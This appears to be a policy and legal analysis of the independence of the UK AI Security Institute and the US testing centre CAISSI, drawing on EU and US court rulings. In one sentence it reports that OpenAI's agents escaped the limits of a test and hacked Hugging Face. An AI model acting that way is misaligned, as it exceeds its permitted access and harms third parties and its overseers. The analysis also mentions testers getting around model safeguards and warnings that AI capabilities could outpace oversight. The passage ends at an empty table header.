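The clause on methods and publication would suit an AI institute well. It would protect the institute's choice of tests, its thresholds, and the wording and release date of its report, and it would take only a sentence or two of legislation. The ministry could still manage the building and the payroll.

Staff at OLAF and Eurostat are Commission officials, and some will want their next job in another Commission department, so a milder form of the Austrian promotion problem remains. But the Commission cannot remove the main safeguards on its own, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, would have to amend the regulations.

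### The rulings and models side by side

The table shows the arrangements at the time of each ruling, along with the current rules for OLAF and Eurostat. "Information" means the executive's right to know about the body's work.

| Body | Location | Instruction | Tenure | Staff | Information | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Irish environmental agency (*Seaport*) | Agency inside the planning department | Under the department's control | Not discussed | Its own | Not discussed | Allowed if its autonomy was real; national court to verify |
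| Austrian data protection authority | Office inside the Chancellery | Banned by statute | Five years, but a superior appraised the managing member | Chancellery officials | Everything, at any time | Failed |
| Polish rail accident investigator | Transport ministry | Acted on the minister's behalf | Chosen by the minister | Ministry ran personnel matters | Not the main issue | Failed |
| US Ombudsperson | State Department | Reported to the Secretary of State | No particular protection | Department staff | Not the main issue | Failed |
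| US Data Protection Review Court | Justice Department | Interference banned by executive order | Four years, with listed grounds for removal | Outside judges, with department support | Not the main issue | Accepted; Latombe appealed |
| OLAF | European Commission | Banned by regulation | Seven years, not renewable | Appointed by its head | Regular reports; outside committee monitors | No comparable ruling |
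| Eurostat | European Commission | Banned for statistics | Appointment on professional criteria | Commission officials | Early access limited and publicly known | No comparable ruling |

In each of the three bodies that failed, an interested part of government had power over the people doing the work, so the body's location within government was not the only reason it failed. *Seaport* does not fit this pattern neatly, because the Northern Irish department also had an interest in its own plan and controlled the agency that reviewed it. The directive's wording explains the different result better than any difference in risk does.

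### What an embedded AI evaluator would need

The next table lists conditions for an evaluator inside government, based on the rulings. Some of the entries go slightly beyond what the judges decided. *Seaport* does not expressly ban instructions, for example, but an opinion could hardly be objective if the department dictated its conclusion. The stricter column also uses the rule on tenure from the Hungarian data protection case.

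| | Functional separation | Complete independence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | A distinct unit, apart from the team whose plans depend on the result | May come under a ministry's budget, but not under its supervision |
| Instructions | None about the content of a finding | A legal ban on all instructions about its work |
| Head | No fixed term needed | A fixed term, closed grounds for removal, and no appraisal or promotion by the ministry |
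| Staff | Its own | Its own, answering only to the head |
| Resources | Its own, with enough time and access to form an opinion | Sufficient, and of no use to the ministry as leverage |
| Information for ministers | No special limit | Limited to matters and conditions fixed in advance |
| Source of the protection | Working arrangements that are real in practice | Legislation that the ministry cannot change alone |

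A ministry could meet the weaker standard in a few months without new legislation. It would have to give the evaluator permanent staff, secure computing and a manager who does not also negotiate investments with AI developers, and let the evaluator's findings reach the decision-maker unaltered. Even with its own staff and computers, an evaluator cannot reliably give an objective opinion if every report passes through a director who is trying to attract a developer's new data centre.

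The Court required real autonomy, so an organisation chart is not enough to show functional separation. Someone outside the ministry, such as a parliamentary committee or national audit office, should check who wrote the test plan and who could change the report, and should compare a few drafts with the published versions. This would not require repeating any tests.

The stricter standard requires harder changes, especially to testers' careers. If testers are ministry officials, nobody in the ministry except the institute's head could appraise them or decide on their promotion. The Austrian case concerned the supervision of officials while they held the post, and the Court did not rule on officials who return to a ministry afterwards. A right to return could still affect a tester's judgement, so the institute might offer permanent contracts to the people who approve reports.

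Ministers would also have to give up unlimited access to the institute's work, but the Austrian ruling leaves room for a specific duty to warn them of serious dangers. A statute could require the institute to tell the security minister within 24 hours if a model gives substantial help with making a biological weapon. This duty would cover one kind of finding, under a condition known in advance, and would not let the minister ask for a draft report about a favoured company.

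OLAF combines the main elements of the stricter standard inside the European Commission, so an institute could in principle meet that standard without legal personality. Such an institute would share little with its ministry beyond a budget heading and perhaps a building, and the ministry would lose much of the control that made an internal institute attractive. Separate legal personality would then be a fairly small further step, and it has a practical advantage for AI testing that was not at issue in the European cases. An institute without it usually has to sign its access agreements with developers in the government's name. The ministry is then a party to those agreements and may be able to renegotiate or end them, even if it can't change the institute's reports.

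## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute measured against the tests

AISI has no legal personality and no statute of its own. It began in 2023 as a directorate, or large internal unit, of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Ministers created it without an act of Parliament and can move, rename or close it without one.

### Where AISI belongs and who runs it

The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT in July 2026. According to *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a government fact sheet, AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. A press release two days later, *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), specified that AISI had joined the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that also contains 10 Downing Street. When AISI published de Zoete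 and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on its website on 30 November, the page's footer still listed the institute as part of DSIT.

Henry de Zoete became director in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Nate Burnikell, a civil servant who had already held several posts at AISI, joined the leadership at the same time. AISI had changed directors twice in about a year. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, went on to run AI policy at DSIT. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Adam Beaumont came from the intelligence agency GCHQ to replace him.

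The director is a civil servant. *Director AISI*, Jobsgopublic's advert for the post, offered £100,000 to £162,500 a year. Officials usually hire civil servants without involving ministers. *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process* (2026), published by Sovereign AI, a government unit that invests in AI, gives this as the reason ministers had no part in hiring the unit's managing partner. If the same rule governed de Zoete's appointment, ministers did not choose him. A similar public statement would settle whether it did.

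It is unclear how long his appointment lasts or on what grounds the Cabinet Office could end it. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists one of his senior staff, AISI's Head of Testing, on a 24-month temporary appointment under an exception to the normal recruitment rules.

AISI's own budget is also hard to establish. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that the Budget had provided another £500 million but gave no separate figure for AISI. The money also has to pay for cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

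### Instructions, tenure and money

AISI fails the test on instructions, as a minister's letter shows. In February 2025 Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told the chair of the Commons science committee that he had "instructed the Institute to take a leading role in testing AI models", whatever country they came from. He had also renamed it and set up a criminal misuse team inside it to work with the Home Office. He wrote that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, because other parts of his department were dealing with those.

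All of these were priorities, and Kyle set them openly, in a letter copied to the libraries of both Houses. That is roughly how a minister ought to steer a safety institute, but no known rule limits ministers to setting priorities. A minister who can tell civil servants what to test can presumably also tell them to skip a test of a particular model or hold back a report. Under the Court of Justice's reasoning in the German cases, that power is enough for AISI to fail, even if no minister ever uses it.

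The rules on publication matter for the same reason. AISI publishes research on its website, but it isn't clear who must approve the research first.

The July reorganisation would be a tenure problem under the Hungarian and Spanish rulings only if it had cut short a protected term, and AISI's directors may not have one. Reorganisation is also disruptive even when nobody loses a job. The Institute for Government, a think tank, argues that DSIT had only just recovered from its own creation, and that moving responsibilities again will bring uncertainty and a loss of focus.

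### The vice-chair, the minister and the appearance of impartiality

Jade Leung's two jobs show how closely AISI's work overlaps with the government's own AI policy. She was AISI's chief technology officer when she also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reports that she divided her time between the two jobs and had earlier led governance work at OpenAI.

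Leung gave up both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced two new roles for her, as AISI's vice-chair and as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. She would also take up a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. In the same announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government makes it easier to build data centres.

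For about a year, a senior leader of the body that tests developers' models was also helping to bring AI investment to Britain. That raises a legitimate doubt under the objective test, however carefully she kept the two jobs apart.

Her new combination of roles is less of a problem, but that depends on what she does in each. The Taskforce exists to spread AI through public services and promote growth, and she advises it on security. If her advice is general, the case resembles *Kleyn*, where the Dutch judges had advised on a bill but had not taken a view on the exact route of the railway. But if she advises the Taskforce that a particular model is safe enough for hospitals, and AISI then tests that model, a bad result would contradict AISI's own vice-chair, which is close to what went wrong in *Procola*. AISI could deal with this by keeping her out of tests of any model she has advised on.

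Narayan's position is harder to fix. He leads the Taskforce and speaks for the government on AISI. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that he also serves in the business department, which controls AI growth, investment and infrastructure. Recusals by AISI's staff cannot remove their minister's interest in good news about AI companies.

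De Zoete's previous job raises a milder version of the same doubt. He was DSIT's investment and AI adviser until the month he took over AISI, according to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*. His politics are probably less of a concern. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) describes him as a former ally of leading Conservatives, but a Labour government brought him back.

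The AI Security Institute also has ties to developers. It advertises a research partnership with Google DeepMind and employs senior people who used to work there or at OpenAI. Former employees can reasonably test their former employer's models after a cooling-off period. If the institute follows the approach of the medicines cases, researchers on a current joint project with Google should not test Google's models at all.

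### Functional separation after the reorganisation

AISI does better on the weaker standard the Court of Justice applied in *Seaport*, which requires real autonomy within a larger authority. The institute has its own computing resources and more than a hundred technical staff.

The move to the Cabinet Office probably helped AISI's independence. At DSIT, one official was responsible for both AISI and "AI opportunities", according to the government's description of the post of *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. The business department is now responsible for attracting AI investment. But the Cabinet Office also took on getting the civil service to use AI, so AISI shares a department with a large potential customer for the models it tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise AISI not to lead the public sector's deployment of AI, to avoid overstretching its technical staff. Independence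 is another reason to stay out of deployment, since AISI would be judging models it had helped to introduce.

To establish whether AISI is autonomous, someone outside the Cabinet Office would have to collect evidence about who can change a draft report. The institute's staff and computers do not prove its autonomy. Parliament is the obvious candidate to collect this evidence, but AISI has not always made itself available. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete in September that a request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that AISI had then offered a date during a recess. De Zoete had only just arrived, and this was a scheduling failure rather than a refusal. Still, no statute requires AISI to report to Parliament.

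### The directors' letter of 29 November

On 29 November 2026 de Zoete and Burnikell sent Burnham a four-page letter about the growing risks of AI. The next day Burnham read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

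The letter counts in AISI's favour in one respect. AISI's directors gave the Prime Minister an alarming judgement and were frank about their uncertainty, and the full text was public within a day. An institute outside government might have struggled to get the same attention.

It is weak evidence of independence, however, because AISI published the letter at Burnham's request and the letter supported the policy he was announcing that afternoon. He called for humans to keep control of AI and promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. A letter warning that the government's own plans for AI in public services were unsafe would have been a much better test. The passages Burnham quoted are also a forecast, which outsiders can't check the way they could check a test result.

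The table gives a verdict on each point so far.

| Test | Result | Document |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions from ministers | Failed | Letter from Kyle, February 2025 |
| Control over its own publications | Unknown | The letter of 29 November shows that the Prime Minister can ask for publication, but not whether he can prevent it |
| Secure term for the director | Unknown | The advert for the post shows the pay, but the grounds for removal are unclear |
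| Secure terms for senior testers | Failed | Civil Service Commission list, 2025: Head of Testing appointed for 24 months |
| Protected budget | Unknown | Prime Minister's Office, November 2026: one sum for several purposes |
| Appearance of impartiality | Failed | Cabinet Office announcement, September 2026, and Koopman on the minister's two departments |
| Functional separation: staff and resources | Passed | AI Security Institute website |
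| Functional separation: real autonomy | Unknown | No outside check of who can change a report |

Several of the unknowns would count as failures under the standard of complete independence, because it requires guarantees in law and AISI has none. A good employment contract would help de Zoete, but the next director might get a worse one.

### Seventeen days without access

Losing access to new models did the most damage to AISI's work in 2026, and none of these tests covers that problem. AISI has always depended on developers to submit models voluntarily. This worked well enough for AISI to test Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before launch.

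In July, however, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, cites a Bloomberg report that earlier in the year the administration had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

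In September Anthropic did not give AISI its new model, Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit a model twice within a month. On 24 September, two days after Burnham met President Trump in New York, the news site Politico revealed that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until the United States had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

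A British official confirmed the story the next day. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to expand access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan announced the following day that AISI was testing frontier models again. One of them was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026).

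AISI probably lost access to Anthropic's models for longer than the 17 days that commentators usually cite. That figure is the time between the two newspaper reports, and Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 when Politico published the first one.

The White House had a defensible reason. A model that finds security flaws is dangerous in the wrong hands, and a government may want to repair its own systems before more people get to use it. But AISI had no means of contesting the decision. As far as anyone has reported, only a request stopped it, and Anthropic appears to have complied. AISI therefore depends on the goodwill of a few companies, which depend on the goodwill of a foreign government. Freedom from British ministers would not have helped AISI, which if anything needed them to argue its case in Washington.

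This dependence could also affect what AISI writes. A tester who knows that a developer can withhold its next model has a reason to be lenient with the current one, which would be "prior compliance" with a company instead of a ministry. There is some evidence against this. A member of the House of Lords said in a June debate, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Mythos and Fable 5 before their launch. Testers afraid of upsetting Anthropic might not have looked as hard.

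AISI can fall back on open-weight models, which anyone can download and test without permission. But it found that the best recent ones only matched the cyber capabilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that could test only open-weight models would often identify dangers months after closed models that posed them had been released.

### The promise of a statute

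Kyle said in November 2024 that an AI bill would make developers' voluntary testing commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, working at some distance from ministers. Three months later he renamed the institute and gave it instructions, and the government has not yet introduced the bill.

Ministers have since described AISI mainly as a source of evidence. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, the government's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), stressed the institute's research into serious risks. In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan replied, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the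 point of use, and that AISI's role was to inform government decisions.

Pressure for a law grew during the summer. The peer who described AISI's findings on Mythos and Fable 5 wanted it to have statutory power to delay or prevent dangerous launches, because Anthropic had released its model despite those findings. The minister replied that AISI had tested both models before launch, but this doesn't answer the complaint that AISI could do nothing about the results. In September the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

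The government's language has become firmer since then. In October, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". Burnham's four principles in November included checks on developers by independent experts, who might work inside the AI companies. He did not promise AISI a statute or explain how these experts would be independent of governments.

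The case for a statute combines two aims that Parliament could pursue separately. The first, protecting AISI from ministers, needs only a short act that bans them from giving instructions on its methods and findings, gives its director a fixed term and lets it publish without approval. Parliament has protected the Office for Budget Responsibility, an official forecaster, in a comparable way. The second aim is to give AISI powers over companies, such as a right to test any frontier model before its release in Britain.

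The usual objections apply more strongly to the second aim. Developers now share models and technical help voluntarily, and might give only the legal minimum if the law compelled them. A British duty would also be of limited use against Washington. It would have given Anthropic a reason to refuse an informal request like the one in September, but a company facing a binding American order would probably obey it and launch late in Britain, or not at all. Even so, a duty on companies that want to sell in Britain seems better than relying on goodwill alone, provided it allows the deeper cooperation AISI already has.

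Protection from ministers has drawbacks too. AISI says that its unusual structure lets it work like a start-up, and the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the Commission helped AISI compete for some of the world's most sought-after specialists. A new public body with its own payroll and procedures might work more slowly, and setting it up would mean another reorganisation. These are good reasons to leave AISI's staff and laboratory where they are for now, but they don't justify letting a minister block a report, because an act could forbid that without moving anybody.

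The first relevant law may be a narrower one, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government plans to amend so that organisations report serious AI incidents and near misses, and so that someone can review the serious ones properly. AISI would be a natural choice for those reviews. It would then be investigating accidents from inside a department that promotes the use of AI across government, and some of the incidents will probably involve systems the government uses. The Court of Justice ruled against Poland over a rail accident investigator in a similar position, so if AISI gets the job, the amendment should forbid ministers from giving it instructions about an investigation.

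## The United States testing centre and the President's power to dismiss

CAISSI, the American counterpart of AISI, also appears to have no statute of its own. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023, under President Biden. During 2026 CAISSI lost two directors and stopped publishing its test reports, and its officials reportedly began to answer to the White House. Congress could try to fix this with a statute, as Parliament could for AISI. But Congress, unlike Parliament, is constrained by a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that the President may dismiss, without giving a reason, the leaders of an agency that exercises executive power, even if a statute requires a reason.

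### Three names and two lost directors

The centre opened as the US AI Safety Institute, a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, says the change was more than cosmetic because it shifted the emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. The present name, adopted in autumn 2026, includes "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

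A new director started in April 2026 and lost the job within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, as was reported on 20 July. The head of NIST has also been acting director since then. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on the safety of certain AI systems.

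On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the report, the three would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time of the April dismissal, though neither report connects the two events. In the Associated Press story in November, two former officials who requested anonymity said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

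The administration has only partly explained this. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leadership closer to AI policymakers. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, replying instead that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the new body has no statutory authority, which is also CAISSI's main legal weakness.

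The centre's budget is $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has urged policymakers to give it more money and support.

### How the centre fares under the European tests

CAISSI fails the test on instructions more clearly than AISI does. No known rule stops the Commerce Secretary from telling the centre what to test or what to publish. If the October report is right, he has also invited two White House officials to help run it. That arrangement would not be independent in any sense the Court of Justice would recognise, although the ABC News story calls CAISSI "an independent division" of the department.

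The new reporting line is informal, which makes the problem worse. Kyle instructed AISI to test models from every country in a public letter. An informal arrangement leaves no such document, so outsiders can't tell whether the White House asks for a summary once a month or comments on every draft. The Austrian data protection authority was found to lack independence partly because the Chancellor could demand information about all of its work at any time, and that power was at least set out in law.

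The centre's leadership also has no visible security of tenure. A director can lose the job within days of starting, and the current acting director holds a second post that could also be lost. There may have been a good reason for the April dismissal, but the government did not have to show one. Under the Hungarian ruling, it would have had to show an objective reason, such as a problem discovered after hiring.

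The halt to public reports is harder to judge, because nobody has established that anyone ordered it. A minister's veto over publication would be a serious defect. But the centre might have stopped finishing reports because it had only $10 million, was losing staff and had no permanent head. Or its officials might have guessed that the White House wanted the reports to stop, which would be the "prior compliance" that worried the Court in the German case. Under the Court's approach, the arrangement is defective whichever explanation is right.

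The impartiality of the testing is open to question because the officials above the testers have reasons to welcome some results more than others. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar, a job Reuters describes as coordinating the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. Cairncross's office asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers.

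Even functional separation, the weaker standard, now looks doubtful. CAISSI has its own staff, but if the administration moves three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, as The Information reported, it will lose some of the separation that the Northern Irish ruling required. Some observers welcome the move because closeness to the President could bring the centre more money and attention. That is a reasonable hope for a body that gives confidential advice, but closeness helps much less with public test results, because readers need to know that the centre would also have published a bad result.

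### The ruling in Trump v. Slaughter

The United States usually addressed this kind of weakness by creating an independent agency, whose leaders the President could dismiss only for a cause listed in a statute. The best-known example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the statute allowed the President to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

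In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of the listed grounds and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which followed *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 decision that upheld the same statute. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

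Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). He began with the text of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one President and makes him responsible for the faithful execution of the laws. The President cannot execute them alone, so other officials have to do it for him. Roberts argued that if the President cannot remove those officials, he cannot answer for what they do, and voters cannot know whom to blame. Roberts found support in a decision of the first Congress in 1789 and in *Myers v. United States* (1926), which upheld the dismissal of a postmaster.

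*Humphrey's Executor* had avoided this conclusion by describing the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial, with no executive power. Roberts thought this untenable because the FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings, and sues for penalties that can reach billions of dollars, all of which he treated as executive. He kept only the old decision's observation that an agency with no executive power might fall outside the rule.

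Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), she argued that the Constitution has no clause on removing officials, that its drafters did not debate the subject, and that the founders' later writings support different views. Congress has been creating independent agencies since 1887, and Presidents have accepted them. Given this record, she thought the Court should not have declared the question closed. Roberts replied that long practice cannot make an unconstitutional arrangement lawful. In 1983 the Court had struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel executive decisions, although Congress had written it into nearly 300 provisions.

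In the German case of 2010, the Court of Justice accepted that a parliament could give an independent authority enough democratic legitimacy. Roberts rejects that kind of answer, arguing that officials who escape the President's control often just become more subservient to Congress. This is a fair warning for an AI evaluator that relies on a legislature to renew its $10 million in funding, but it is at least as good an argument for a secure budget as for letting the President dismiss officials at will.

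### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, could stay in office while her lawsuit continues. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 because he believed she might have made false statements in mortgage agreements before she joined the bank. Her 14-year term runs until 2038, and the law allows removal only "for cause". Roberts also wrote this opinion, which does not settle whether Trump has good cause to remove her.

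Much of its reasoning resembles that of the EU's Court of Justice in the Hungarian case. Roberts rejected the government's argument that courts could not review the President's reasons. A valid cause must show that the governor is unfit for the post, and a wish for a "more congenial" replacement is not enough. Otherwise any past mistake could serve as a pretext, and the governor would know this when deciding "what to say and how to vote". Roberts also wrote that both the appearance and the fact of independence matter to the bank's design. Five American justices therefore accepted the premise of the Hungarian ruling, that the threat of dismissal alone can change an official's decisions.

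They applied it only to the Federal Reserve, because the founders had kept the First and Second Banks of the United States out of the President's control. An AI evaluator has no such historical precedent. Congress could not solve this by putting the evaluator inside the Federal Reserve, because Roberts warned in a footnote that the ruling does not cover new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

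Just Security's *The Federal Reserve Exception to the Slaughter Rule* argues that the exception rests on bad history, because the early banks were private companies, whereas the Federal Reserve's board is a public regulator. The essay also notes that only Justice Brett Kavanaugh fully endorsed Roberts's approach in both cases, so a change of one or two justices could shrink or widen the exception. A wider exception might cover other work that needs non-partisan administration. AI testing could plausibly be included, since its results would lose their value if people suspected political influence. But no court has yet ruled this way, so Congress would be unwise to design an evaluator that depends on such a ruling.

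*Cook* is more useful as a description of fair procedure. Before removing an official who has a fixed term and can lose it only for cause, the President must explain the evidence, offer a way to respond and set a deadline. A social media post demanding Cook's resignation did not meet these requirements. If Congress can validly give a testing director such a term, the director should get at least the same procedural protections.

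### Whether testing is executive power

Under *Slaughter* an agency exercises executive power when it executes "a congressional mandate against private parties". Roberts declined to define the outer limits of that power but noted, citing the 1976 case *Buckley v. Valeo*, that some offices have only powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. Justice Clarence Thomas did not join this part of the opinion, but the other five members of the majority did.

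Suppose Congress set up a testing board outside the Commerce Department and gave its members six-year terms with protection from dismissal. At first the board tests only the models that developers volunteer, and publishes the results. Because it gives no orders, it has a good claim to be investigative and informative, and a stronger one if it sends its reports to Congress. If the board mainly advises the President on which models the government should buy, it is helping the executive, and the passage from *Buckley* fits it less well.

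If Congress then let the board demand access to any frontier model, the result would become uncertain. The majority considered the FTC's investigations together with its power to enforce its own orders, and called the combination executive. Yet congressional committees can also compel people to produce evidence, so compulsion alone does not seem to make an inquiry executive. The board would be safer if it had to ask a court to enforce its demands, and safer still if a committee of Congress issued them.

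Finally, if Congress let the board block the release of a dangerous model, such a block would plainly be a mandate against a private party, and the President could then dismiss the board's members at will.

The closest existing body is probably the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and makes non-binding recommendations. But it also hears appeals about pilots' licences, so a ruling on whether the President can dismiss its members might not settle the question for a board that only tests. Jed Shugerman, a legal historian, writes in The Regulatory Review's *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service?* (2026) that Roberts left room for other independent agencies, "but it is a dark and small room". Another critic, writing there in *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris*, considers the majority's definition of executive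 power about as broad as anyone could imagine.

CAISI would have trouble using even that limited room while it remains in the Commerce Department. Roberts ended his discussion by holding that everyone within the President's "general administrative control" must be removable at will, and a unit of the Commerce Department is clearly within that control. European judges were fairly flexible about where an evaluator sat in government as long as it had real autonomy, but in the United States its location may determine whether Congress can protect its leaders from dismissal at all.

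### Directors and testers below the top

Most people who test models for a government are not agency heads, and *Slaughter* may not apply to them. American law divides federal officials into three groups. Principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries and FTC commissioners, have no superior except the President. Inferior officers have significant authority but work under a principal officer. Everyone else is an employee. CAISI's director works under the head of NIST and the Commerce Secretary, so the director is at most an inferior officer.

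In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court held that Congress may restrict the removal of inferior officers whom department heads appoint. Later decisions described an exception to the President's removal power for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. A director who runs tests and reports the results but has no say over what happens to the model fits that description fairly well. On this reading, Congress could let the Commerce Secretary appoint CAISI's director for five years and allow removal only for listed reasons.

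Bednar (2026), in *Slaughter's Silence*, argues that the only defensible reading of the ruling limits it to principal officers. He says the administration may read it differently because Roberts wrote throughout of the President's "subordinates", which could include anyone in the executive branch, and left out the assurance about the civil service that earlier opinions had given. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the language was "extraordinarily broad". The Congressional Research Service says it is also uncertain whether the President could now dismiss an inferior officer without going through the department head who appointed them.

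For ordinary testers, the Civil Service Reform Act still allows most removals only for a cause that will "promote the efficiency of the service", but this protection is hard to enforce. Dismissed employees must first complain to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member federal body that has already held that it cannot constitutionally apply the act to certain employees. They can go to court only afterwards, and winning may not get them their jobs back. In a case Bednar describes, a judge found that the administration had unlawfully dismissed thousands of recent recruits but would not order it to take them back, because they had found other jobs and many of their posts no longer existed. AI testers can find new jobs faster than most civil servants, so dismissals might permanently empty a testing team even if every member later won in court.

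Fear of retaliation already appears to have grown among federal employees. Bednar cites a 2024 survey in which 72 percent said they could report a suspected violation of law without fear of reprisal, and a more recent one in which only 22.5 percent felt confident of this. The two surveys may not be strictly comparable, and Bednar attributes the fall in morale to the administration's wider treatment of the workforce, not to *Slaughter*. But a tester who doubts she can safely report a violation will probably also hesitate to write a report that embarrasses a company the White House favours.

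### Evaluators outside the President's reach

Congress could place the evaluator in the legislative branch. The Government Accountability Office audits federal spending for Congress, and the President cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. A testing office there would fit the passage from *Buckley* better than any body in the executive branch, because its purpose would be to inform legislation. It could not fine a developer or stop a release, since the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. Intelligence agencies might also be slower to give it classified information about cyber or biological threats.

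Such an office would depend on Congress instead of the President. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on scientific questions for two decades, by ending its funding. Protection from dismissal did not prevent that, so a new testing office would need a budget that covers several years.

The President has even less control over private bodies. Roberts mentioned the Boy Scouts of America and Georgetown University as organisations that have charters from Congress but not necessarily any executive power. Congress could charter a non-profit testing laboratory in the same way, and the President would have no more right to dismiss its director than the head of a university. The same would be true of the outside auditors planned under the White House Accord, a voluntary pact with AI companies, and of the evaluation clearinghouse that the Federation of American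 Scientists has proposed. But federal oversight can bring a private body under presidential control. In *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down the removal protection of a board that regulated company auditors under the supervision of a federal agency. The board was formally a non-profit corporation, but it had government powers. A private evaluator therefore stays outside the President's control only while somebody else decides what to do about its findings.

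The states have more freedom than any of these bodies. *Slaughter* concerns the President's control over the federal executive, so it does not prevent a state such as California from giving the head of its testing office a fixed term and a closed list of grounds for removal.

### Three bills for a federal regulator

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Because of the power to block models, the President could almost certainly dismiss the regulator's head at will under any of the proposals, whatever term of office the final text provides. The proposals differ in what they would require of the people who do the tests.

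| Proposal | Distinctive power | Likely effect on the testers' independence |
|---|---|---|
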